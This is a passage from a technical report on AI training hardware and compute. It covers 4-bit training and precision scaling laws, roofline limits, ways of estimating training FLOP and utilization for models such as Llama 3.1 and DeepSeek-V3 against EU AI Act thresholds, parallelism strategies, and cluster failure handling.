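These small gaps matter because loss falls very slowly with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls roughly as compute to the power 0.05. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4% takes about 8% more compute, a gap of 1% takes 22% more, and a gap of 1.5% takes 35% more. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning drop less than this suggests. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, although it did somewhat worse at coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a smaller model in the same family as Ultra, reports that switching to 8 bits near the end lowered the loss but brought no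 lasting gain in test scores.

The result for Ultra is encouraging but less certain than the others. A copy trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits may not catch up with a model trained in 16 bits from the start, so the true gap may be larger. The copy taken at 16 trillion tokens ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but training was becoming unstable in both formats by then. Nearly all the 4-bit evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips.

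### Precision as a loss of parameters

Several research groups have looked for a law that predicts the damage in advance. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model with short numbers behaves like a smaller model with long ones. In the usual formula for loss, an effective number of parameters then replaces N:

L = A·(N·f(P))^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + E.

Here D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits, and A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The factor f(P) lies between 0 and 1. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a form of f(P) that approaches 1 as P grows, so each added bit helps less than the one before.

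If f were 0.8 at 4 bits, a model with 10 billion parameters would perform like one with 8 billion. The developer could make up for the loss by making the model 25% larger. If operations ran twice as fast, the larger model would still train 1.6 times as fast as the original. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of a given amount of compute.

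*QuEST* (2025) finds the best trade-off between size and quality at around 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3 bits and clearly ahead of longer formats. But *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found large deviations from the earlier law at low precision. Its own law treats exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size separately, and predicts that a low-precision model eventually gets worse when trained on more data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows no sign of this. When Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits, the early gap was 0.27% at 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% at 10 trillion and 0.25% at 16 trillion. Both findings can be right, because larger models and smaller blocks can train on more data before reaching the predicted turning point. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), what is known about how low precision scales still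 comes mainly from experiments, so results at 4 bits are weak evidence for how training at 3 or 2 bits would perform.

### How much speed is left in shorter numbers

Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training makes the arithmetic at most twice as fast on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. The whole run speeds up by less, because attention, the layers in 16 bits, the weight updates and the communication between chips do not get faster. If the multiplications that move to 4 bits took 80% of an 8-bit run's time, the whole run would be 1.7 times as fast on the GB200 and 2.1 times as fast on the GB300.

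The one published measurement of a full run is much lower. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of roughly 20% over 16 bits for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, though the arithmetic is at least four times as fast. Making only 22% of the original running time four times as fast would give the same speedup. The multiplications probably took a larger share than that, and the work of scaling and rounding numbers to 4 bits probably offset some of the time saved. Large models should gain more because their matrices are bigger. Still, by the conversion above, a 20% gain disappears if the loss ends up 1% higher.

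Using fewer than 4 bits currently offers little gain. Blackwell has no shorter floating-point format, and *QuEST* found no advantage in 3 bits over 4. Shorter numbers have provided much of the increase in chip speed over the past few years, but they can add little more unless researchers find a way to train with fewer than 4 bits.

### The roofline model

An accelerator's main memory consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the accelerator can move between this memory and its arithmetic units. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte. Together they set a limit:

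attainable speed = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Engineers call this limit the roofline model because, on a graph of speed against intensity, it rises in a straight line and then flattens at the peak rate, like a roof. To the left of the bend, faster arithmetic units don't increase speed.

In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 must perform about 299 multiply-adds for every byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, according to *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second, but it moves only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second.

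Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M·K·N multiply-adds. In 8 bits each number is one byte, so if the chip reads both inputs once and writes the result once, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Dividing the bytes by the multiply-adds gives the condition for a balanced chip:

1/M + 1/N + 1/K = 1/299.

Square matrices must have sides of about 896 for the chip to reach its peak speed. With sides of 300, the chip does only 100 multiply-adds per byte and reaches a third of that peak.

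The number of multiply-adds a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory depends mostly on the shortest side of the matrices it multiplies. A language model multiplies a matrix of weights by a batch of tokens, and when the batch is small, enlarging the weight matrix hardly raises this number. With 8 tokens and a weight matrix of 8,192 × 8,192, the chip performs about 8 multiply-adds per byte and can reach no more than 2.7% of its peak speed. This is usual when a model generates text for a few users at a time. In training, a chip normally processes thousands of tokens together, so the big multiplications are limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

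Other steps do far fewer operations per byte of data moved. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every six bytes, which limits an H100 to about 0.6 teraFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of its 16-bit peak. Such steps account for a tiny share of the operations in training but a larger share of the time. Programmers shorten them by combining them with a neighbouring multiplication, so that the chip reads the data from memory once instead of twice.

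Mixture-of-experts models make the large matrix multiplications smaller, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* sends every token to 22 of the 512 experts in a layer. If a chip held one such layer and processed 8,192 tokens at once, each expert would get 352 on average. Multiplying those tokens by an expert's 2,048 × 5,120 weight matrix in 4 bits, with results in 16 bits, would take about 400 multiply-adds per byte moved to or from memory. A B300 needs about 840 per byte to reach its 4-bit peak, so memory bandwidth would limit it to just under half that peak.

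*Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) shows how the limit on a chip's speed can shift from arithmetic to data movement. The experiment multiplied large matrices on a chip like the H100 that can also read the memory of an attached CPU. When all the data was in the chip's own memory, arithmetic limited the speed. Moving just one matrix to the slower CPU memory made data movement the limit, and speed dropped, most of all in the short number formats that the chip processes quickly.

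### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

The table gives the makers' ratings without sparsity. Peaks are for the fastest floating-point format that each chip offers for training.

| Accelerator | Format | Peak (petaFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 16-bit | 0.312 | 2.04 | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 1.98 | 3.35 | 591 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 8-bit | 1.98 | 4.8 | 412 |
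| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4-bit | 9 | 8 | 1,125 |
| Google TPU7x (2025) | 8-bit | 4.6 | 7.4 | 620 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 4-bit | 13.5 | 8 | 1,690 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 35 | 22 | 1,590 |

From the A100 to Vera Rubin, memory bandwidth grew 11-fold and peak arithmetic rate grew 112-fold. Most of the difference comes from using number formats with fewer bits. For 8-bit arithmetic alone, the ratio of peak rate to bandwidth went from about 590 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 560 on the B200 and B300, then to about 800 on Vera Rubin, so bandwidth grew roughly as fast as the 8-bit rate until this year.

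Shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes, which makes the change less severe than the last column suggests. But the arithmetic units usually output results in 16 or 32 bits, even when the inputs have only 4. With 16-bit results, square matrices need sides of about 460 to keep an A100 busy, 1,200 for an H100 and 2,400 for Vera Rubin. Large models still have matrices of that size, but the margin is shrinking, and it shrinks further when developers split each matrix among many chips.

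A chip's rated memory bandwidth is a best case. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) measured 1,490 gigabytes per second when copying data on a Blackwell workstation card rated at 1,792, or 83% of the rating.

### Idle gaps, power and heat

The roofline assumes that the chip always has its next operation ready. Each operation runs as a small program, called a kernel, and starting one takes time. If a model consists of many small kernels, the gaps between them add up. Zand and colleagues used power draw as a sign of idle time, since an idle chip draws little. On ViT-Large, an image model with a few large multiplications, the B300 drew 95% of its 1,100-watt limit and ran 21% faster than the B200. On ConvNeXt-Base, which consists of many small steps, the B300 drew only 36% of its limit and was 5.6 times slower than the B200. They could not tell whether the slowdown came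 from starting kernels or from immature Nvidia software for the new chip. If it was the software, later versions may recover much of the lost speed.

Training a mixture-of-experts model combines several of these losses. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software rewritten to reduce memory traffic, waiting and communication. On 512 B300s, with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters, the software reached 858 teraFLOP/s of useful work per chip, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about a fifth of the chip's 8-bit peak. Part of the shortfall comes from exchanging data between chips, and part from repeating some calculations to save memory, which reduced speed by about a fifth in a separate test.

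When a chip does stay busy, it can run into its power limit. Switching transistors takes energy, and the chip lowers its clock speed if it would otherwise draw more power than its cooling can handle. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, measured this on Tenstorrent's Wormhole, an accelerator with 64 cores and an 85-watt power limit. As they multiplied matrices on more and more cores in the chip's most precise mode, it reached the power limit with 32 cores active. With all 64 active, the clock had fallen to 57% of its normal speed, and throughput levelled off at about 31 teraFLOP/s, less than half the chip's rated peak of 64 teraFLOP/s.

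Nvidia's chips behave in the same way, though the published losses are smaller. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* found that matrix multiplication ran slower on random numbers than on zeros, because multiplying random numbers switches more transistors, which pushed the chip close to its 350-watt limit. Benchmarks that multiply zeros can therefore overstate a chip's speed. Moving data also uses power that could otherwise go to arithmetic. Kuruppu and colleagues changed an attention program on the H100 so that it moved less data inside the chip. The arithmetic units were no busier than before, but the clock ran faster and throughput rose by up to 3%. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), the H200 was slightly slower than the H100 at 64-bit matrix multiplication when both were held to the same power, because the H200's faster memory left less power for arithmetic.

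Cooling varies within a data centre, so chips of the same model can run at different speeds. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu et al., 2025) found that GPUs in hotter positions slowed down during training and delayed the others, which had to wait for their results. In one incident, a power failure in a single server made its GPUs more than four times slower, which slowed the whole training run.

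## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Analysts estimate the compute of a training run either by counting the operations the model needed or by working out how many the hardware performed. A run's compute can't be calculated from chip data sheets alone, because chips fall short of their peak rates by amounts that vary from one run to the next.

The counting method applies the 6ND rule, which needs only the model's active parameter count and its number of training tokens. Companies that publicly release a model's weights usually publish both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak rate and the utilization. It is useful when a company keeps its model's size secret but has described its data centres.

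Utilization is the weak point of hardware estimates, since a company that does not disclose its model's size seldom discloses utilization either. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) often assumed 30% for models whose utilization could not be determined. The compute estimate is proportional to utilization, so if the chips in fact reached 40%, an estimate that assumes 30% is a quarter too low.

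### Model FLOP utilization

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilization (MFU) in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates their definition, which amounts to

MFU = tokens per second × (6N + 12LHQT) ÷ P.

P is the combined peak rate of all the chips, and the bracket is the number of operations the model needs per token. The term 6N covers the parameters, and the other term covers attention for a model with L layers, H attention heads (units that work in parallel) in each layer, heads of size Q and sequences of T tokens. The attention term counts attention in full, including the half that goes unused.

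*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses nearly the same count for a model with 8 billion parameters, but leaves out the embeddings. With 32 layers, 32 heads of size 128 and sequences of 8,192 tokens, the model needs 57.9 billion operations per token, 22% of them for attention. If an H100 trained this model at 7,000 tokens per second, it would do 4.05 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an MFU of 41% relative to the chip's 16-bit peak. Because the calculation needs no readings from inside the chip, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) proposes using MFU in simulations of training runs.

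Chips often do more operations than the model requires. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the chips have. Many training programs therefore discard these results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, so the chips do about 8N operations per token instead of 6N. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes the repeated operations.

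The difference can be large. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) tested a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s. With full recalculation, the MFU was 42.1%. It rose to 54.2% when they recalculated only some attention steps, whose results take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recalculate, and spread the other intermediate results over more chips. The chips were about equally busy in both runs, with an HFU of roughly 56% in the first and 55% in the second, but a quarter of their work in the first run was recalculation.

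Using hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) in the hardware method gives the number of operations the chips performed, which can be a third higher than the 6ND estimate for the same run.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about this model to compare the two methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

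which is also Meta's own figure. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, count 2,448 billion operations per token for the same model at a sequence length of 4,096, and their count leads to 3.82 × 10²⁵. Meta mostly trained on longer sequences of 8,192 tokens. By the formulas above, attention at that length adds 4% to the 6ND figure, or 8% if the unused half counts too.

On the hardware side, Meta used up to 16,384 H100s. In the main configuration each chip did 400 teraFLOP/s of useful work, an MFU of 41%. At that speed the whole job takes

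3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds,

or 67 days, which makes 26 million chip-hours. The real run must have taken longer, because one stage used only 8,192 chips and because hardware failures interrupted the work. An outsider who knew the 26 million hours and assumed a utilization of 30% would arrive at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter below the count. That is a tolerable error for most purposes.

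### DeepSeek-V3 and the choice of denominator

For DeepSeek-V3, with its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training, the long main stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same peak rates. Each chip therefore did

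3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s but only 17% of its 8-bit peak, and DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

The numerator also depends on the convention chosen. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. The table shows the results of applying different conventions to this speed.

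| Operations counted | Billion FLOP per token | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 222 | 35% | 17% |
| With attention to earlier tokens | 250 | 39% | 19% |
| With the full attention calculation | 280 | 44% | 22% |

Published work disagrees on which peak throughput to divide by. Zhao and colleagues use the 16-bit peak, while *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* uses the peak for whatever format the run used. Neither choice quite fits DeepSeek-V3, because its attention step and output matrix stayed in longer formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides by the 16-bit peak even for 4-bit training, and explains that the result measures training speed, not how busy the 4-bit units are. Such a figure could in principle exceed 100%.

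None of this affects the compute estimate as long as the utilization and the peak rate follow the same convention. Mixing conventions is an easy mistake. Multiplying DeepSeek's chip-hours by the 8-bit peak and by the 44% utilization measured against the 16-bit peak gives 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the 6ND figure.

DeepSeek may have calculated its total chip-hours from the training speed instead of adding up logged hours. It gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion training tokens comes to exactly the reported total of 2.664 million. If so, the total leaves out any time lost to interruptions, though DeepSeek describes the run as very stable.

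### Measured values since 2022

Two reports from 2026 add more recent values. *Mecellem Models* covers further training of small existing models on Turkish legal text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection, with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. All percentages below are shares of the 16-bit peak.

| Model | Chips and format | MFU |
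|---|---|---|
| 530-billion-parameter test model (2022) | 2,240 A100s, 16-bit | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,192 H100s, 16-bit | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s, 16-bit | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, sequences of 131,072 tokens | 16,384 H100s, 16-bit | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s, mostly 8-bit | 39% or 44% |
| Mecellem, 1.7 billion parameters (2026) | up to 400 H100s, 16-bit | 20% |
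| Test model of Tao and colleagues (2026) | 512 B300s, mostly 8-bit | 38% |
| Beam (2026) | B300s | 18–21% |

A short test, such as the one on 2,240 A100s, can overstate a training run's average utilization. Beam's chips reached 21% utilization while training ran steadily, but averaged only 18% over the whole run. Using 21% for the full length of the run would overstate the compute by about a sixth.

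A chip with a lower MFU can still train faster. An MFU of 54% on an A100 is 169 teraFLOP/s, 41% on an H100 is about 400, and 21% on a B300 is roughly 500. Peak throughput has risen faster than the throughput developers achieve, so a default MFU of 30% or 40%, which suited the H100, may be too high for newer chips, particularly when they train mixture-of-experts models.

### Estimating models whose makers publish little

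Outsiders know neither N nor D for most of the leading commercial models, but Epoch AI estimates these models' training compute and publishes the values in a database. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* draws on that database and separates the values that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. It lists the hardware, the model's cost and its benchmark scores as possible bases for an estimate.

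An estimate based on cost divides the money spent by the hourly price of a chip to get chip-hours. DeepSeek, for example, assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for its H800s. At that price, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours, which yield 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s with an MFU of 40%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had little more than comments suggesting a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars. It estimated the training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, and labelled the value "low-precision".

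A benchmark estimate infers a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is public. This works only if the developer gets about as much ability out of each operation as the developers of those models did. A company with unusually good methods would appear to have used more compute than it did. These estimates are also poor evidence on whether more compute leads to better scores, because they assume that it does.

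Epoch AI labels its weakest estimates of training compute "speculative". Its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, comes from reasoning about related models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Opus 4 almost certainly took more because it is a larger model.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a credible public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known run. At an MFU of 40%, 100,000 H100s would take about 146 days to complete the run. At 30%, they would do 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time. Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty" in its estimate, which relies mostly on public statements by xAI that it calls "often vague".

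Larger runs may well have taken place since Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No one has published a credible estimate of this size, but that may be due to secrecy as much as to any slowdown.

### What the estimates leave out

Epoch AI counts only the final run that produced a model as training compute. This excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which can use more compute than the final run. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for its overall development. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which it projected would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. DeepSeek's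 figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for all training stages of DeepSeek-V3 also excludes earlier research and trial runs.

A 6ND estimate of a model's training compute also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. At 2N operations per token, writing a trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-V3's whole pre-training required.

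Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious gap in compute estimates for recent models. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. The model has to write each attempt, called a rollout, before it can learn from it. Each token takes about 2N operations to write and 6N to learn from, or 8N in all, but outsiders rarely know how many tokens the rollouts contained. Writing rollouts also uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training, so a utilization measured in pre-training does not apply. Suppose a developer uses half its chip-hours for pre-training at 40% utilization and half for reinforcement learning at 10%. An analyst who assumes 40% throughout overestimates the total compute by 60%.

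The figures Reflection released for Beam show how uncertain compute estimates can be. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning used 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts. That is about 7 million chip-hours, roughly three times what pre-training would have needed at an MFU of 18%. At 10% of the chips' 16-bit peak, those hours would yield 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute of pre-training. Counting tokens instead can give a much lower estimate. If rollouts averaged 50,000 tokens, 100 million of them would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

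For the hardware figure to be right, rollouts would have to average about 340,000 tokens, which seems long even for a model with a context window of a million tokens. The true value is probably nearer the lower estimate, although attention over long texts would add to it.

### Thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. Providers of models in this category have extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

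For many models, even a large error in the estimate would not change their legal status. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 about 50 times. But the estimated range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1 to 4 × 10²⁵, begins at the threshold, so a true value slightly below that range would put the model under it. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of 10²⁵, but an analyst who multiplied its chip-hours by the 8-bit rating with sparsity (3,958 teraFLOP/s) and by the published MFU of 44% would get 1.7 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that it was over the threshold.

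Developers can estimate compute more accurately because they can measure each stage of training separately. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a European language model, includes a stage-by-stage estimate for the AI Act. In the main stage, which ran on up to 512 GPUs, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) averaged 21%. It fell to 14% in training on longer texts and to 8% in a later stage on 64 GPUs, and it stayed below 10% in the final tuning. Applying the 21% figure to the 64-GPU stage would have overstated that stage's compute by a factor of more than 2.5.

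As reinforcement learning grows, outsiders will find it harder to tell which models exceed the compute threshold. If Beam's chips ran at 10% of their peak during reinforcement learning, its total training compute would be about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. At 11%, it would be just over. With rollouts of 50,000 tokens, the total would be less than half the threshold.

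## Dividing a training run among many chips

Training Llama 3.1 405B took at least 26 million chip-hours, or about 3,000 years on one H100. The model also would not fit on one H100, because its parameters take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form and the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split both the work and the model among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. They can give each chip different data, a different part of each layer, different layers or different experts, and large runs combine several of these methods.

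### Copies of the model: data parallelism

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the batch. Each group computes a different gradient, so the groups have to add their gradients together before they can all make the same update.

Suppose n chips each hold one number and all of them need the sum. It takes at least n − 1 messages before any chip can have the total, and another n − 1 to pass it to the rest. For a model with N parameters, the traffic is therefore

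2N × (n − 1) words per update,

where a word is one number. Each copy receives a little under 2N words, however many copies there are.

Meta's main configuration for Llama had 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 chips, so each chip handled 3.2 billion parameters. The chips sent gradients as 32-bit numbers. If the updated weights came back in 16 bits, each chip received about 19 gigabytes per update, which takes 0.4 seconds over its 400-gigabit-per-second network link. By comparison, an update on 16 million tokens took about six seconds. Most of the exchange can run during the backward pass, because the gradients of the top layers are ready first.

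Chips stand idle when one copy of the model is slow, because the other copies cannot update without its gradient. Adding copies also helps less and less, because a bigger batch saves few training steps beyond the critical batch size. At some point, more copies only divide the same batch into smaller shares. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the batch the same and halved each copy's share from 32 sequences to 16. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives this smaller share as the reason utilization fell from 43% to 41%.

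### Pieces of a matrix: tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism cuts up the weight matrices themselves. Each chip multiplies by its own piece and gets a partial result, and the chips add these up before going on. This happens in every layer, forward and backward, and the next multiplication usually has to wait for the sum. For a group of T chips, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the traffic at about

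8bL × √(d_model × d_ff × T) words per update,

where b is the number of tokens in the batch, L the number of layers, d_model the model's width and d_ff the width of the longer lists inside each layer. With four times as many chips, total traffic doubles. Each chip then receives half as much data but has only a quarter of the arithmetic to do, so communication takes up a growing share of its time. The square root applies to large groups, where the software cuts each matrix in both directions. Small groups cut in one direction only, and their traffic grows almost in proportion to the number of chips.

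### Stages: pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers, called a stage. A stage sends the next one a single list of d_model numbers per token, and a list of the same length comes back in the backward pass. That is very little traffic. The trouble is waiting. If the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment, so the software cuts the batch into m microbatches that follow one another. The last of P stages still has nothing to do until the first microbatch has passed the P − 1 stages before it, and the same delay occurs in reverse on the way back. The idle share of the time is

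(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m).

With 16 pipeline stages and 16 microbatches, the chips are idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. With 64 microbatches, they are idle for 19% of the time. But a chip has to read its weights from memory again for every microbatch, so if the microbatches are too small, memory bandwidth limits throughput, as the roofline model describes.

Another remedy is interleaving, in which each group of chips holds several separate blocks of layers and every microbatch passes through the group several times. With i passes, i × m replaces m in the formula, and traffic grows by a factor of about i. Meta interleaved its 16 stages. If each microbatch was one sequence and made eight passes (the number of passes is a guess), the idle share was 5.5% with 32 sequences per copy and 10.5% with 16. That difference alone would lower utilization from 43% to just under 41%, close to what Meta measured.

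Chips can in principle avoid idle time entirely. In the backward pass, the stage below needs only the gradients for its own outputs, so chips can postpone calculating the gradients for the weights until they would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that does this, which requires at least 2P − 1 microbatches and needs about twice the memory of an interleaved schedule.

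### Scattered experts: expert parallelism

In a mixture-of-experts model, different chips can hold different experts. For each layer, the software sends every token's list of numbers to the chip that holds its expert. If each token uses one expert, the traffic levels off as chips are added, because a token moves at most once between layers. Models that send each token to many experts, such as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* with 22, send more data and then have to combine the experts' results.

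Chips are idle when a layer's tokens are divided unevenly among them. If eight chips share 8,000 tokens and one gets 1,500, the other seven average about 930 and are idle for nearly 40% of the time the layer takes.

### Fast and slow links

For Llama on 16,384 chips, the formulas give roughly 10¹⁵ words per update for tensor parallelism, 10¹⁴ for data parallelism and 10¹³ for the pipeline without interleaving. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects eight GPUs. NVLink can deliver about 450 gigabytes per second to each H100, nine times as much as the GPU's network link. Meta ran data parallelism over the longest routes because its exchanges can overlap with calculation.

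The Llama cluster's servers were grouped into pods of 3,072 GPUs, and within a pod every chip could use its full 50 gigabytes per second at once. Between pods, the network could carry only a seventh of that if all the chips sent data at the same time. Distance also adds delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta cluster spread over four buildings. Latency there is 7 times as high between racks as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones of a building and 30 times as high between buildings.

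Nvidia's GB200 racks extended NVLink from 8 chips to 72 and doubled its speed, so tensor and expert parallelism can use much larger groups without using the slower network outside the rack. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes one of these racks with 28.8 terabits per second of outside connections. That is still 50 gigabytes per second per chip, so sending data out of the rack is now 18 times slower than sending it within the rack. Vera Rubin racks also connect 72 chips and double NVLink's speed again. Google builds its fast network differently, by wiring each chip directly to its neighbours. A TPU v5p pod connects 8,960 chips this way.

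### Utilization in larger clusters

Utilization does not always fall as clusters grow. According to *MLSYSIM* (2026), Google trained PaLM at 46.2% on 6,144 TPUs in two pods, even though the ordinary data-centre network joined the pods. In Meta's test on 98,304 H100s, each chip did about 450 teraFLOP/s, or 45% of its 16-bit peak, which is more than Llama reached on a sixth as many chips. (If the test used 8-bit arithmetic, the comparison flatters it.)

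The job had grown along with the cluster. Meta's test model had several trillion parameters and took about 20 seconds per update, so each chip did nearly four times as much arithmetic between updates as in the Llama run. In MLPerf, where the job stays the same size, larger clusters do lose efficiency. Sequence length also affects efficiency. For its longest texts, Meta also split each sequence among 16 groups of chips, and utilization fell to 38%.

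### Failures

All these figures describe a cluster in which every chip is working. In ordinary training, one broken GPU stops the whole job. The software then replaces the server, reloads the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) and repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

Over 54 days of Llama's training, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, and the other 419 came about once every three hours. Hardware faults, most often in GPUs and their memory, caused or probably caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Automatic systems handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The table shows effective training time, which is the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. It includes a ByteDance job from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

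| Training job | Chips | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 | over 90% |
| Recurring Meta job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta estimate, full restart after each failure | 98,304 | 44% |
| Meta estimate, other copies keep training | 98,304 | 80% |

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at this size, and a full restart takes 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, which gives the 44%. The restart takes this long partly because setting up the connections between GPUs takes about 200 seconds on 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000.

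This estimate may be too pessimistic. Meta's 32,000-chip job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the larger cluster would fail every 51 minutes and lose only about 20% of its time to restarts. But the calculation leaves out the work the chips have to repeat.

Meta uses data parallelism to tolerate failures. The cluster holds 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 chips. When a chip fails, its copy drops out and the other 11 continue. The repaired copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to its first update, after which all 12 are identical again. In the test, training stopped on all copies for about three minutes when one failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned, though software fixes should halve the first delay. If each failure stops training for three minutes, effective training time is 80%.

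Meta could run only one short experiment at full size. Meta tested the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs and found no lasting decline.

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) have several groups of chips process the same data, so that no gradient is lost when a failure occurs. In their simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, training finished 40–50% sooner than with plain duplication. But the method needs two to three times the computation, which makes sense only if failures would otherwise waste more than half of the cluster's time.

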